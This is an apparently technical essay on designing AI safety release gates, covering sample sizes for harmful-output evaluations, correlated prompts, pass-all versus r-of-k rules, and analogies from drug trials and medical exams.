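An evaluation's pass rate depends on how often candidates misbehave, how many items the evaluation has, and how many failures it allows. The evaluator chooses the last two, and a bad choice can make a gate with several evaluations hold back most acceptable candidates.

### From failure rate to pass rate

Factory inspectors face a similar problem when they test a sample of parts to decide whether to accept a whole shipment. In *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on such inspections, a plan consists of two numbers: the number of items tested, n, and the largest number of failures allowed, c. If each item fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing is the probability of c failures or fewer. With c = 0 this is (1 − p)ⁿ, and with c = 1 it is

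(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Statisticians call a graph of this chance against p the plan's *operating characteristic curve*.

Suppose a model must produce harmful outputs on fewer than 1% of prompts, and the evaluator wants to show this with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% must then pass at most 5% of the time. If the evaluator tests n prompts and allows no failures, such a model passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Allowing one failure requires 473 prompts, and allowing three requires 773. The table shows points on the curves for these three failure limits.

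| True failure rate | 299 items, no failures allowed | 473 items, one allowed | 773 items, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.3% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 79.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 46.0% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The plans are equally likely to fail a model at the limit, but they differ greatly in how often they fail models well below it. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still fails the 299-item evaluation about a quarter of the time, because a single harmful output means failure.

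The difference grows when the model has to pass several evaluations. The next table is for a model with a true rate of 0.1% on each of five properties, where each property is tested with separate, independent items.

| Failures allowed in each evaluation | Items in each | Chance of passing one | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 88% |
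| 3 | 773 | 99% | 96% |

To give this model at least an 80% chance of passing all five evaluations, the evaluator needs 3,140 items in total instead of 1,495. A model that barely meets the limit would still usually fail.

The threshold has to be stricter than the limit it is meant to enforce. The main test in the Chinese standard for generative AI uses 1,000 questions and allows 10% unsatisfactory answers. If the questions are independent, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% passes such a test about 53% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the assessor would have to allow at most 84 unsatisfactory answers instead of 100.

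The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, scored the same 9,000 responses from the model GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions. The failure rate was 1.3% when only harmful responses counted, 1.7% when other failures to refuse counted too, and 7.8% when gibberish also counted. With a limit of 2%, the model would look acceptable under only the first two definitions.

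### What a pass shows

The chance that a passing model meets the limit depends partly on the true failure rates of all the models tested, so a pass at 95% confidence does not mean that this chance is 95%. If one model in ten has a true failure rate of 0.1% and the rest have a rate of 1%, only 62% of the models that pass the 299-item evaluation have the lower rate.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the sample size from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and before testing the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evaluator should then release it only if the results make it at least 100 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the model must answer 915 prompts without a failure. After 299 prompts without a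 failure, it is only about 4.5 times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

The number of items needed also rises as the limit falls. With no failures allowed and 95% confidence, the number is roughly 3 divided by the limit, or 2,995 items for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Of the eight published test suites Kaur examined, seven have enough items for a limit of 1%, but none has enough for 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100 questions. A developer that runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a failure can claim a failure rate below 0.57% on similar prompts, which is useful for common harms but gives little information about rare, catastrophic ones.

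A requirement that compares two models usually needs more test items than one that sets a fixed limit. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate.

Better attacks can partly replace more prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an expert attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. If unsafe models fail 0.1% of fixed prompts and safe models fail 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to give the same evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An evaluator therefore has to know how often the attack works on safe models as well as unsafe ones, and few developers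 publish these rates.

These calculations apply only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The difference is partly intentional, since the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, but it means that a low failure rate on them does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

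### Repeated and related prompts

An evaluator might reach 300 responses by running 30 prompts ten times each. How much the evaluator learns from them depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. The table shows the chance that a model with an overall failure rate of 1% produces all 300 responses without a failure.

| How failures are spread | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails in 1% of runs | 5% |
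| Prompts differ moderately (correlation of 0.1 between runs of one prompt) | 12% |
| 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do | 74% |

In the last case, running a prompt again adds no information, so the effective sample size is only 30. The middle figure comes from the beta-binomial model, applied to prompts instead of candidates.

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the *design effect*,

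1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 responses are worth about 158 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation when applied to a pass rule. A model with a 1% failure rate would get through 158 independent items 20% of the time, not 12%. Under the beta-binomial model, the evaluator needs 43 prompts with ten runs each to bring the chance below 5%.

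The same problem occurs when different prompts come from one template, or when one set of prompts is used on several models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by giving the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval widens in proportion to the square root of the design effect, so the published intervals in the Gemini study should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

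The loss of effective sample size can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated an average of about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Models tended to get nearly all the questions from a rule right or nearly all of them wrong, with a correlation of about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions had been independent.

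Asking an automated judge to rate the same response several times has the same weakness, because the judge mostly repeats its own mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. Adding more ratings brings the effective number closer to 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings, and in that paper the limit was about three independent ratings at best.

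One solution is to average the responses to each question, then calculate the uncertainty from the spread of these averages. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, recommends this, following work by Miller. It also notes that common corrections for clustering tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. If an evaluation has only ten prompt templates, the evaluator may therefore need to write more templates rather than adjust the statistics.

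Repeating prompts is still useful for finding occasional failures. Broadwater ran 90 prompts on four models, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, more prompts showed at least one failure with 100 runs than with three. We would expect this whenever failures are intermittent, even if the average failure rate stayed the same. Repetition shows how often a model fails on these 90 prompts, but the evaluator needs new prompts to learn how the model behaves on others.

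A report on an evaluation that repeats prompts should also specify whether it counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes 328 prompts with five responses to each, and four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%. If all the harmful responses came from those four prompts, they could make up anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the model would meet a limit of 1% of responses.

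### Why a pass-all gate needs no correction

The calculations so far set the chance of wrongly passing each evaluation at 5%. A gate that requires a candidate to pass all five evaluations also clears an unacceptable candidate at most 5% of the time. Suppose a candidate violates at least one requirement, such as the limit on fraud. It can be cleared only if it passes the fraud evaluation, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other evaluations can block it, but they can't make it more likely to be cleared. The 5% limit therefore holds for any number of evaluations, however strongly their results are correlated.

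Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The starting assumption is that the candidate violates at least one requirement, which is a union of possibilities. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* define the results that overturn this assumption as the intersection of those that would overturn each part. Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, applied the idea to products that must meet several quality standards. The buyer tests each quality separately and accepts the product only if it passes every test. Berger found that the highest chance of accepting a bad product is then exactly the level chosen for the individual tests. The chance is highest for a product that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others.

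An evaluator who corrected for the number of evaluations anyway would needlessly hold back acceptable candidates. The Bonferroni correction, a common one, divides the error level by the number of tests. With five evaluations, each would use a level of 1% instead of 5%, which requires 459 items with no failures. The earlier model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass all five only 10% of the time, instead of 22%.

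A correction is necessary if one success is enough. In the FDA's earlier example of ten independent endpoints, the Bonferroni correction would reduce the chance of a false result from 22% to at most 2.5%. An r-of-k gate with r smaller than k can also be passed in more than one way, so the argument that pass-all gates need no correction does not apply to it.

A developer can accidentally weaken a requirement to pass every evaluation. If it scores the fraud evaluation with two judges and reports the better result, the candidate has two chances to pass that evaluation. The FDA warns drug companies about the same problem and tells them to choose their endpoints and analyses before they see the results. For a safety evaluation, this would mean choosing the prompts, the judge, the definition of a failure and the threshold in advance.

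### Required endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators have long experience with tests that a product must pass together. One example in the FDA's guidance is drugs for migraine, which causes pain but also nausea or sensitivity to light or sound. One way to show that a drug works is to show both that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom. Trials of combination vaccines likewise must show an effect against each disease the vaccine is meant to prevent.

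The guidance requires no correction of the error level for such co-primary endpoints, for the same reason as in the intersection-union test. However, a trial that must succeed on every endpoint is more likely to miss a real benefit. The *power* of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent endpoints, its *joint power*, the probability of detecting both effects, is 64%. The FDA recommends a larger trial, with about 90% power for each endpoint, so that the joint power is at least 80%. For a typical comparison of averages, raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more patients.

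Joint power corresponds to the chance that a model with given failure rates passes the gate. With five independent evaluations that each have 80% power, that chance is only 33%. Raising it to 80% requires 95.6% power in each evaluation. The FDA advises drug companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints in a trial, because of the loss of power. An AI developer often cannot limit itself to two evaluations, since it may have more than two safety requirements that it isn't willing to drop.

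It is usually easier to add test items to an evaluation than patients to a clinical trial. But some evaluations rely on expert attackers, and these are more like trials for rare diseases, where a large enough sample might be impossible to find, as Kunz, Stallard and colleagues (2016) mention in *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*.

### How correlation changes the sample size

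Correlation between a trial's endpoints raises its joint power, the chance of detecting an effect on all of them, so the trial needs fewer patients. In *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model*, McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) calculated how many patients a trial with four endpoints needs to reach 80% power. In the table, the drug has the same small effect on all four endpoints.

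| Correlation between endpoints | Patients per group if all four effects are required | Patients per group if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,766 | 591 |
| 0.3 | 1,692 | 744 |
| 0.5 | 1,617 | 867 |
| 0.8 | 1,439 | 1,117 |

A trial with only one of these four endpoints would need about 1,090 patients per group. Requiring success on all four raises that number by 62% if the endpoints are uncorrelated and by 32% if their correlation is 0.8. When success on any one endpoint is enough, correlation increases the required sample size, because correlated endpoints don't provide four separate chances to succeed.

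Correlation matters less if one endpoint is much harder to pass than the others. In another example from McMenamin and colleagues, the drug has a large effect on two endpoints and a small one on the other two. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 reduces the number of patients per group by only 8%, from 1,772 to 1,625. A trial testing only the endpoint with the smallest effect would need about 1,570 per group.

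To use these figures, a company has to estimate the correlation before the trial starts. *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* (Sørensen, Blanche and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with data from an earlier trial. The method splits each test result into contributions from individual patients, then measures how strongly the contributions to two results are correlated. It doesn't assume a particular copula or other model of how the endpoints depend on each other.

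They applied the method to a planned heart-disease trial with four endpoints, using data from the earlier SELECT trial. Cardiovascular deaths counted towards all four endpoints, so the correlations between endpoints were high, from 0.48 to 0.85. The powers for the individual endpoints were 90%, 90%, 82% and 43%.

| Assumption about the four results | Chance of showing all four effects |
|---|---|
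| Independent | 28% |
| Estimated correlations | 42% |
| Perfectly correlated | 43% |

Assuming independence would have understated the joint power by a third. But the endpoint with 43% power keeps the joint power low under any correlation, so the company would have to strengthen or drop that endpoint to improve its chances substantially. Sørensen and colleagues caution that the new trial may differ from the old one and suggest repeating the calculation with slightly higher and lower correlations.

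Kunz and colleagues study how to estimate the correlation during a trial without revealing which patients received the drug. The simplest method treats all patients as one group. In their simulations, this worked well when the groups had the same averages. When the averages differed, it could turn a true correlation of −0.8 into an estimate of about −0.4, for the same reason that mixing acceptable and unacceptable candidates distorted the correlation earlier.

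AI developers can rarely expect the same savings. A trial measures every endpoint on the same patients, so an unusual sample affects all the results together. Safety evaluations usually test each property with different prompts. For one fixed model, the random choice of fraud prompts therefore doesn't affect the privacy results, and the model's chance of passing both evaluations is the product of its chances of passing each. This is true even if models that do well on fraud usually do well on privacy too. That correlation affects how many candidates pass both, but it doesn't reduce the number of items needed to give a particular model an 80% chance of passing everything. An evaluator could expect some savings if the evaluations shared prompts, for example by scoring the same responses for both fraud and privacy violations.

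### The dispute over looser levels

Raising the two-sided error level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 would make each test easier to pass without enlarging the trial. The FDA calls this unacceptable because each endpoint represents an essential aspect of the disease, and a looser level would weaken the evidence on each one.

Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, argue that this may be stricter than necessary. The usual one-sided level is 0.025, meaning that a drug with no effect on an endpoint has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If a drug has no effect on either of two endpoints and the tests are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. This is one fortieth of the 2.5% that the FDA accepts for a single endpoint. A level of about 0.158 for each test would bring the joint error back to 0.158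 × 0.158, or 2.5%. (Their text prints "0.025%", but the calculation gives 0.025, which is 2.5%.)

A trial with 80% power for each endpoint at the usual significance level would have about 96% at the looser one. The joint power for two independent endpoints would rise from 64% to 93% without adding patients.

However, the calculation covers only drugs that have no effect on either endpoint. A migraine drug might relieve pain very well and do nothing for nausea. At the looser level, it would almost always pass the pain test and would pass the nausea test 15.8% of the time, so its chance of approval would be up to 15.8%, more than six times the intended maximum of 2.5%. At the usual level, the intersection-union test guarantees that this chance is at most 2.5%.

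Niehaus and colleagues concede that the FDA is right if the goal is to be sure of an effect on each endpoint. They define a good procedure as one that limits the chance of approving drugs without "the requisite benefits". If both benefits are required, a drug with only one doesn't qualify, so the looser level fails their own criterion.

The proposed looser level is easier to defend if the regulator cares about the average risk instead of the worst case. Suppose 90% of unacceptable drugs fail on both endpoints, and 10% fail on only one and easily pass the other. At the looser level, 3.8% of these drugs would be approved, compared with 0.3% at the usual level. A level between the two would bring the average to 2.5%, but to choose it the regulator would need to know how often unacceptable drugs fail on just one endpoint.

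The regulator would also need to know the correlation between the tests, as Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge. If the correlation is 0.5, a drug with no effect on either endpoint passes both tests about 6% of the time at the looser level, instead of 2.5%. They suggest calculating the exact adjustment for each trial, which they consider fairly straightforward. The intersection-union test does not require an estimate of the correlation.

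The looser error levels would be much riskier for a safety gate with several separate requirements. With five independent evaluations and a joint error of 5%, each could have an error level of 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At that level, 60 items with no failures would be enough in each evaluation to enforce a 1% limit on the failure rate. A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of fraud prompts, twice the limit, and never fails on the other four properties would be cleared 30% of the time. With 299 items in each evaluation, it would be cleared 0.2% of the time.

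## How strict the gate should be

After choosing its evaluations, a developer still has to decide how many of them a candidate must pass. In an October 2026 preprint, Pollanen treats this as a design problem and judges each gate by its retention and its *precision*, the probability that a cleared candidate is acceptable. The preprint's tables are calculated from a model with assumed error rates, not measured from real release procedures.

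### Precision depends on the pool

Suppose a pool has Ω unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. The gate clears a share σ of the acceptable candidates (the retention) and a share q of the unacceptable ones (the *false-clearance rate*). For each acceptable candidate in the pool, it therefore clears on average σ acceptable and Ω × q unacceptable candidates, so

precision = σ/(σ + Ω × q) = 1/(1 + Ω × q/σ).

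The gate affects precision only through the ratio q/σ. To reach a target precision τ, this ratio must be at most (1 − τ)/(τ × Ω). With 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one (Ω = 100) and a target of 99%, the limit is about 0.0001, so an acceptable candidate must be at least about 10,000 times as likely to pass the gate as an unacceptable one.

Pollanen's main example uses that pool, with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for every evaluation. If the evaluations are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is acceptable by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17. The odds start at 1 to 100 and reach about 101 to 1 after eight passes, which is a precision just above 99%. A pass-all gate with eight evaluations therefore meets the target, and it keeps 0.95⁸, or 66%, of acceptable candidates.

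Better training or better evaluations would reduce the number of passes needed. If the pool had as many acceptable as unacceptable candidates, four passes would be enough for 99% precision, and the gate would keep 81% of the acceptable candidates. If the pool stayed the same but each evaluation missed only 10% of unacceptable candidates, five passes would be enough, and the gate would keep 77%.

### Why a stricter gate raises precision

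The table below shows how many candidates, from a pool of 1,000 acceptable and 100,000 unacceptable ones, would pass exactly a given number of evaluations. It is based on Pollanen's figures for 20 evaluations with a latent correlation of 0.3.

| Evaluations passed | Acceptable candidates | Unacceptable candidates | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 555 | 94 | 86% |
| 19 | 213 | 266 | 44% |
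| 18 | 102 | 500 | 17% |
| 17 | 53 | 840 | 6% |
| 16 | 31 | 1,200 | 3% |

A gate that requires 18 passes clears every candidate in the first three rows, and about half of them are acceptable. Raising the requirement to 19 excludes the group with exactly 18 passes. That group has the lowest share of acceptable candidates of the three, so precision rises to 68%.

Pollanen proves that this always happens in the one-factor model if acceptable and unacceptable candidates have the same latent correlation. The two groups' hidden scores then have the same distribution, except that the acceptable group's is shifted upwards. Passing more evaluations is evidence that a candidate has a higher chance of passing each one, and candidates with a higher chance are more likely to be acceptable.

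A stricter gate can lower precision when evaluation results are not equally correlated among acceptable and unacceptable candidates. Suppose each of 12 evaluations independently fails 5% of acceptable candidates, while the same 30% of unacceptable candidates pass all 12 and the other 70% fail all 12. In a pool of 500 acceptable and 500 unacceptable candidates, an 11-of-12 gate clears 441 acceptable and 150 unacceptable ones, a precision of 75%. A pass-all gate clears the same 150 unacceptable candidates but only 270 acceptable ones, a precision of 64%. Precision falls because the pass-all gate also holds candidates with exactly one failure, all of whom are acceptable in this example.

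Even when the proof applies, it is a poor reason to choose a pass-all gate. With 20 independent evaluations, a 15-of-20 gate has a precision of 99.6% and keeps almost every acceptable candidate. Requiring all 20 passes would bring precision very close to 100% but keep only 36% of acceptable candidates.

### The number of evaluations needed under a pass-all gate

In the same model, adding evaluations to a pass-all gate raises precision towards 100%, but retention falls towards zero because every acceptable candidate has some chance of failing each new evaluation. Correlation determines how much retention the developer must give up to reach a given precision. The table shows Pollanen's results for the pool with 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one.

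| Latent correlation | Evaluations for 90% precision | Retention | Evaluations for 99% precision | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

Correlation has this effect because an unacceptable candidate that has passed several evaluations will probably pass the next one too. Twenty passes multiply the odds that a candidate is acceptable by about ten billion if the evaluations are independent, but by only about 590 if their latent correlation is 0.3.

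The last row is only a mathematical illustration. No developer has 5,182 safety evaluations with equal error rates, and a larger collection would probably contain groups of similar evaluations, which a single correlation cannot describe. The figures also apply only to the one-factor model. Pollanen points out that dependence can even help in other cases. If acceptable candidates always got the same verdict on two evaluations, and unacceptable ones always got different verdicts, comparing the two verdicts would separate the groups perfectly.

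### Choosing the most lenient gate that meets the target

Pollanen recommends setting a precision target and then requiring the smallest number of passes that meets it. Each additional required pass can only lower retention, so the most lenient gate that meets the target keeps the most acceptable candidates. If no gate meets the target, the developer should report this rather than default to a pass-all gate.

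The next table gives the chosen gate for a 99% target in the same pool, with retention in brackets.

| Latent correlation | 10 evaluations | 20 evaluations | 40 evaluations | 80 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (60%) | 15 (almost 100%) | 24 (almost 100%) | 41 (almost 100%) |
| 0.1 | None | 19 (74%) | 34 (97%) | 64 (99%) |
| 0.3 | None | None | None | 80 (28%) |
| 0.5 | None | None | None | None |

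When evaluations are weakly correlated, a developer can add more of them and require a smaller fraction of passes. At a correlation of 0.1, a gate that requires passing all 13 evaluations keeps 56% of acceptable candidates, while a gate with the same precision target that requires passing 34 of 40 keeps 97%.

This method works less well at higher correlations. With a very large number of evaluations, the noise in each one averages out, and the number of passes reveals the hidden trait that a candidate's scores share. But some unacceptable candidates have a trait that lets them pass about as many evaluations as an ordinary acceptable one. Pollanen's formulas therefore imply that, however many evaluations it uses, an r-of-k gate that reaches 99% precision in this pool can't have retention above about 54% at a latent correlation of 0.3, or about 13% at 0.5. To do better, the developer would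 need evaluations with fewer errors or less correlation, or a pool with a larger share of acceptable candidates.

### A sweep of 500 checkpoints

Pollanen applies the method to an invented training sweep with 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are acceptable. The developer has 12 evaluations with the same error rates as before. The developer assumes a latent correlation of 0.2, but the true value might be 0.4.

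| Passes required | Retention at 0.2 | Precision at 0.2 | Unacceptable cleared at 0.2 | Retention at 0.4 | Precision at 0.4 | Unacceptable cleared at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8% | 56.9% | 7.2 | 92.8% | 26.5% | 25.7 |
| 11 | 86.0% | 79.2% | 2.3 | 86.1% | 40.2% | 12.8 |
| 12 | 62.1% | 93.7% | 0.4 | 69.4% | 61.6% | 4.3 |

Even if the developer is right about the correlation, no gate reaches 99%. Pass-all comes closest, at 93.7%, and would need 22 evaluations to reach 99%. If the developer uses pass-all with fewer, it is accepting a lower standard, and Pollanen argues that it should do so explicitly.

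If the true correlation is 0.4, the same pass-all gate has a precision of only 61.6%, and the expected number of unacceptable checkpoints it clears rises from 0.4 to 4.3. The developer would need 216 evaluations for 99% precision. Precision is 32 percentage points lower than at the assumed correlation, about twice the drop from relaxing the gate from 12 passes to 11 at that correlation. The developer could not detect the mistake from the verdicts alone, because it doesn't know which of the cleared checkpoints are acceptable.

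Higher correlation raises retention under a pass-all gate and lowers it under a 10-of-12 gate. An acceptable checkpoint has 0.6 false alarms on average at either correlation (12 × 0.05). At the higher correlation, these fall on fewer checkpoints, so the share with none, which a pass-all gate releases, rises from 62.1% to 69.4%. But the checkpoints that do have false alarms tend to have more of them, so the share with three or more, which a 10-of-12 gate holds, rises from 5.2% to 7.2%. At 11 of 12, the two effects almost cancel out.

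Precision here is the chance that a randomly chosen cleared checkpoint is acceptable, which may differ from the chance for the one the developer releases. With a correlation of 0.4, the pass-all gate would clear about seven acceptable and four unacceptable checkpoints. If the developer picked the most helpful of them, and models that answer harmful requests also tend to score well on helpfulness, the chance that the released model is acceptable could be well below the 61.6% precision.

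### When leniency is legitimate

An r-of-k gate is suitable only when all the evaluations test the same requirement. This is assumed in the results above, where an unacceptable candidate has a 30% chance of passing each evaluation. If the evaluations test separate requirements, a candidate that is dangerous only in its potential for fraud has a 30% chance of passing the fraud evaluation and a 95% chance of passing each of the others.

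If all four evaluations in a 3-of-4 gate test for fraud and their errors are independent, the gate has an 8% chance of clearing a candidate that is dangerous in that respect. If they instead test for fraud, weapons, self-harm and privacy, the chance rises to 90%, because the candidate can fail the fraud evaluation and still pass the other three.

A two-level gate allows for mistaken verdicts without waiving any requirement. The developer runs k evaluations for each hazard, and the candidate must pass at least r of them for every hazard. The table compares such gates with simpler ones for four hazards, again assuming independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate.

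| Gate | Total evaluations | Acceptable candidates cleared | Candidates dangerous only on fraud cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 12 | 54% | 1.7% |
| Any 10 of 12 | 12 | 98% | 48% |
| 2 of 3 for every hazard | 12 | 97% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 for every hazard | 20 | 91% | 2.9% |

With 12 evaluations, the two-level gate keeps about as many acceptable candidates as the 10-of-12 gate but clears less than half as many dangerous ones. Its false-clearance rate of 21% is still high, because three evaluations per hazard, each with a 30% miss rate, cannot provide much evidence. With five evaluations per hazard, the two-level gate clears only slightly more dangerous candidates than the pass-all gate and keeps 91% of acceptable ones, compared with 54% for the pass-all gate.

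A developer can set the false-clearance limit separately for each hazard, as in the intersection-union test, because the rules for the other hazards can only make it harder for a candidate to pass. Retention losses, however, add up across hazards. If false alarms on different hazards are independent, retaining 90% overall across four hazards requires retaining about 97.4% on each. The developer also needs to divide the precision target among the hazards. If at most 0.25% of cleared candidates violate each of the four requirements, at most 1% violate at least one.

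The advantage of the two-level gate depends on how correlated the evaluations within each hazard are. If the three fraud evaluations always give the same result, a 2-of-3 rule is no better than a single evaluation, and the gate clears 29% of candidates that are dangerous on fraud. The developer also has to check that evaluations grouped under one hazard measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often measure different things.

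Medical schools use two-level rules too, sometimes with the levels reversed. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes an exam at Michigan State University with six graded cases, each with an actor playing the patient. A student must show minimum competence in communication, history-taking and physical examination to pass a case, and must pass at least four cases to pass the exam. This makes sense if the cases repeatedly test the same skills. A student who is consistently bad at physical examinations fails every case, while one who makes uncharacteristic mistakes with two patients can still pass. The equivalent for an AI agent would be several scenarios that each test the same set of requirements. This structure would be a mistake if each scenario contained a different hazard.

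### Averaging the scores instead

When several tests measure one requirement, their average score should be more reliable than a count of passes, because it also reflects how far each score is from its threshold. *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (Homer, 2023) compares the two methods in a British exam for doctors who trained abroad. Candidates receive a score on each of 18 short practical tasks, called stations. Over 442 sittings, the total score had a reliability of 0.76 and the number of stations passed had one of 0.73, so counting passes lost little information. The loss might be larger with only three or five evaluations per hazard.

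An average across separate requirements can hide a failure on one of them, even when the average is measured precisely. A model that gives satisfactory answers to 80% of fraud prompts and 96% of prompts on each of three other hazards has a true average of 92%. If the threshold is 90%, adding more prompts only makes this model more likely to pass an averaging rule.

Measurement error is a more serious argument against a strict pass-all rule, even for separate requirements. *Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) reports Lord's 1962 result that separate cut-offs are not the best rule when scores contain measurement error, even if a person needs a sufficient true score on every test. Suppose a candidate scores exactly at the threshold on two evaluations and has a 50% chance of a high enough true score on each. If the errors are independent, it has a 25% chance of meeting both requirements.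 A second candidate scores slightly below one threshold, with a 40% chance of meeting that requirement, and so far above the other that it almost certainly meets it. Its chance of meeting both is about 40%, but the pass-all gate clears the first candidate and holds the second.

A developer can fix most of this problem by making the thresholds stricter. If a candidate exactly at each threshold has a 95% chance of meeting that requirement, one that barely passes both evaluations has about a 90% chance of meeting both requirements. The rule would still hold back some slightly better candidates, but it would no longer clear candidates that are probably unacceptable. Stricter thresholds also keep the gate simple, whereas Lord's approach would require the developer to estimate the size of the measurement errors and the distribution of true scores.

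### What happens when exams change the rule

Many medical exams require candidates to reach an average mark and pass a minimum number of stations. *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) reports that the usual reason is to stop candidates from making up for too many weak stations with a few strong ones. For example, the University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) requires medical students to reach an overall mark and pass at least two thirds of stations.

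Requiring a minimum number of passes can have a large effect or none. Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, examined 32,234 results from the same British exam, which now usually has 16 stations. Candidates used to need to pass 10 of the 16 stations and reach a minimum total score. Since 2024, the required number of passes has depended on the difficulty of the stations. The examiners plot each candidate's number of passes against their total score, draw a line of best fit and read off the number of passes at the minimum total score, rounded up. The required number was nine in about half of the 16-station exams and ten in nearly all the others.

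| Result | Share under the old rule | Share under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient score and enough stations | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Sufficient score but too few stations | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Enough stations but insufficient score | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 27.3% | 24.8% |

If only the total score counted, 69.6% would have passed. Lowering the required number by one in about half of the exams raised the pass rate by nearly five percentage points, because many candidates were close to the limit. The data are not enough to determine how many of the extra passes were correct, since nobody knows which candidates were competent. But the result suggests that if a developer replaces some evaluations in an r-of-k gate with harder ones and leaves r unchanged, the gate will become stricter without anyone intending it.

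In a much smaller exam, requiring a minimum number of station passes made no difference. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports on 13 trainee surgeons who took eight stations. Nine passed on total score alone, and nine passed when they also had to pass half the stations. Only one passed all eight. Two stations had pass rates of 31%, so under a pass-all rule most trainees would have failed because of either one alone.

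Under a pass-all rule, the chance of passing can also vary greatly with the number of tests, their correlations and their reliabilities, as Werner (1991) found by simulating 18 exams in *Component vs. Composite Grading*.

Comparing the accuracy of such rules requires knowing or estimating each person's true ability. Douglas and Mislevy (2010) developed a simulation method for this in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*. The method simulates true scores, adds measurement error, applies the rule to both sets of scores and counts how often the decisions differ. Yocarini used it to compare rules for first-year university students, who were graded from 1 to 10. The figures below are averages over simulated programmes that varied in the number of tests and resits, the correlation between tests and the reliability of the tests.

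| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | Passing students who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 95% |
| Average of at least 5.5 and no test below 4 | 14% | 41% | 94% |
| At least 5.5 on every test | 31% | 21% | 68% |

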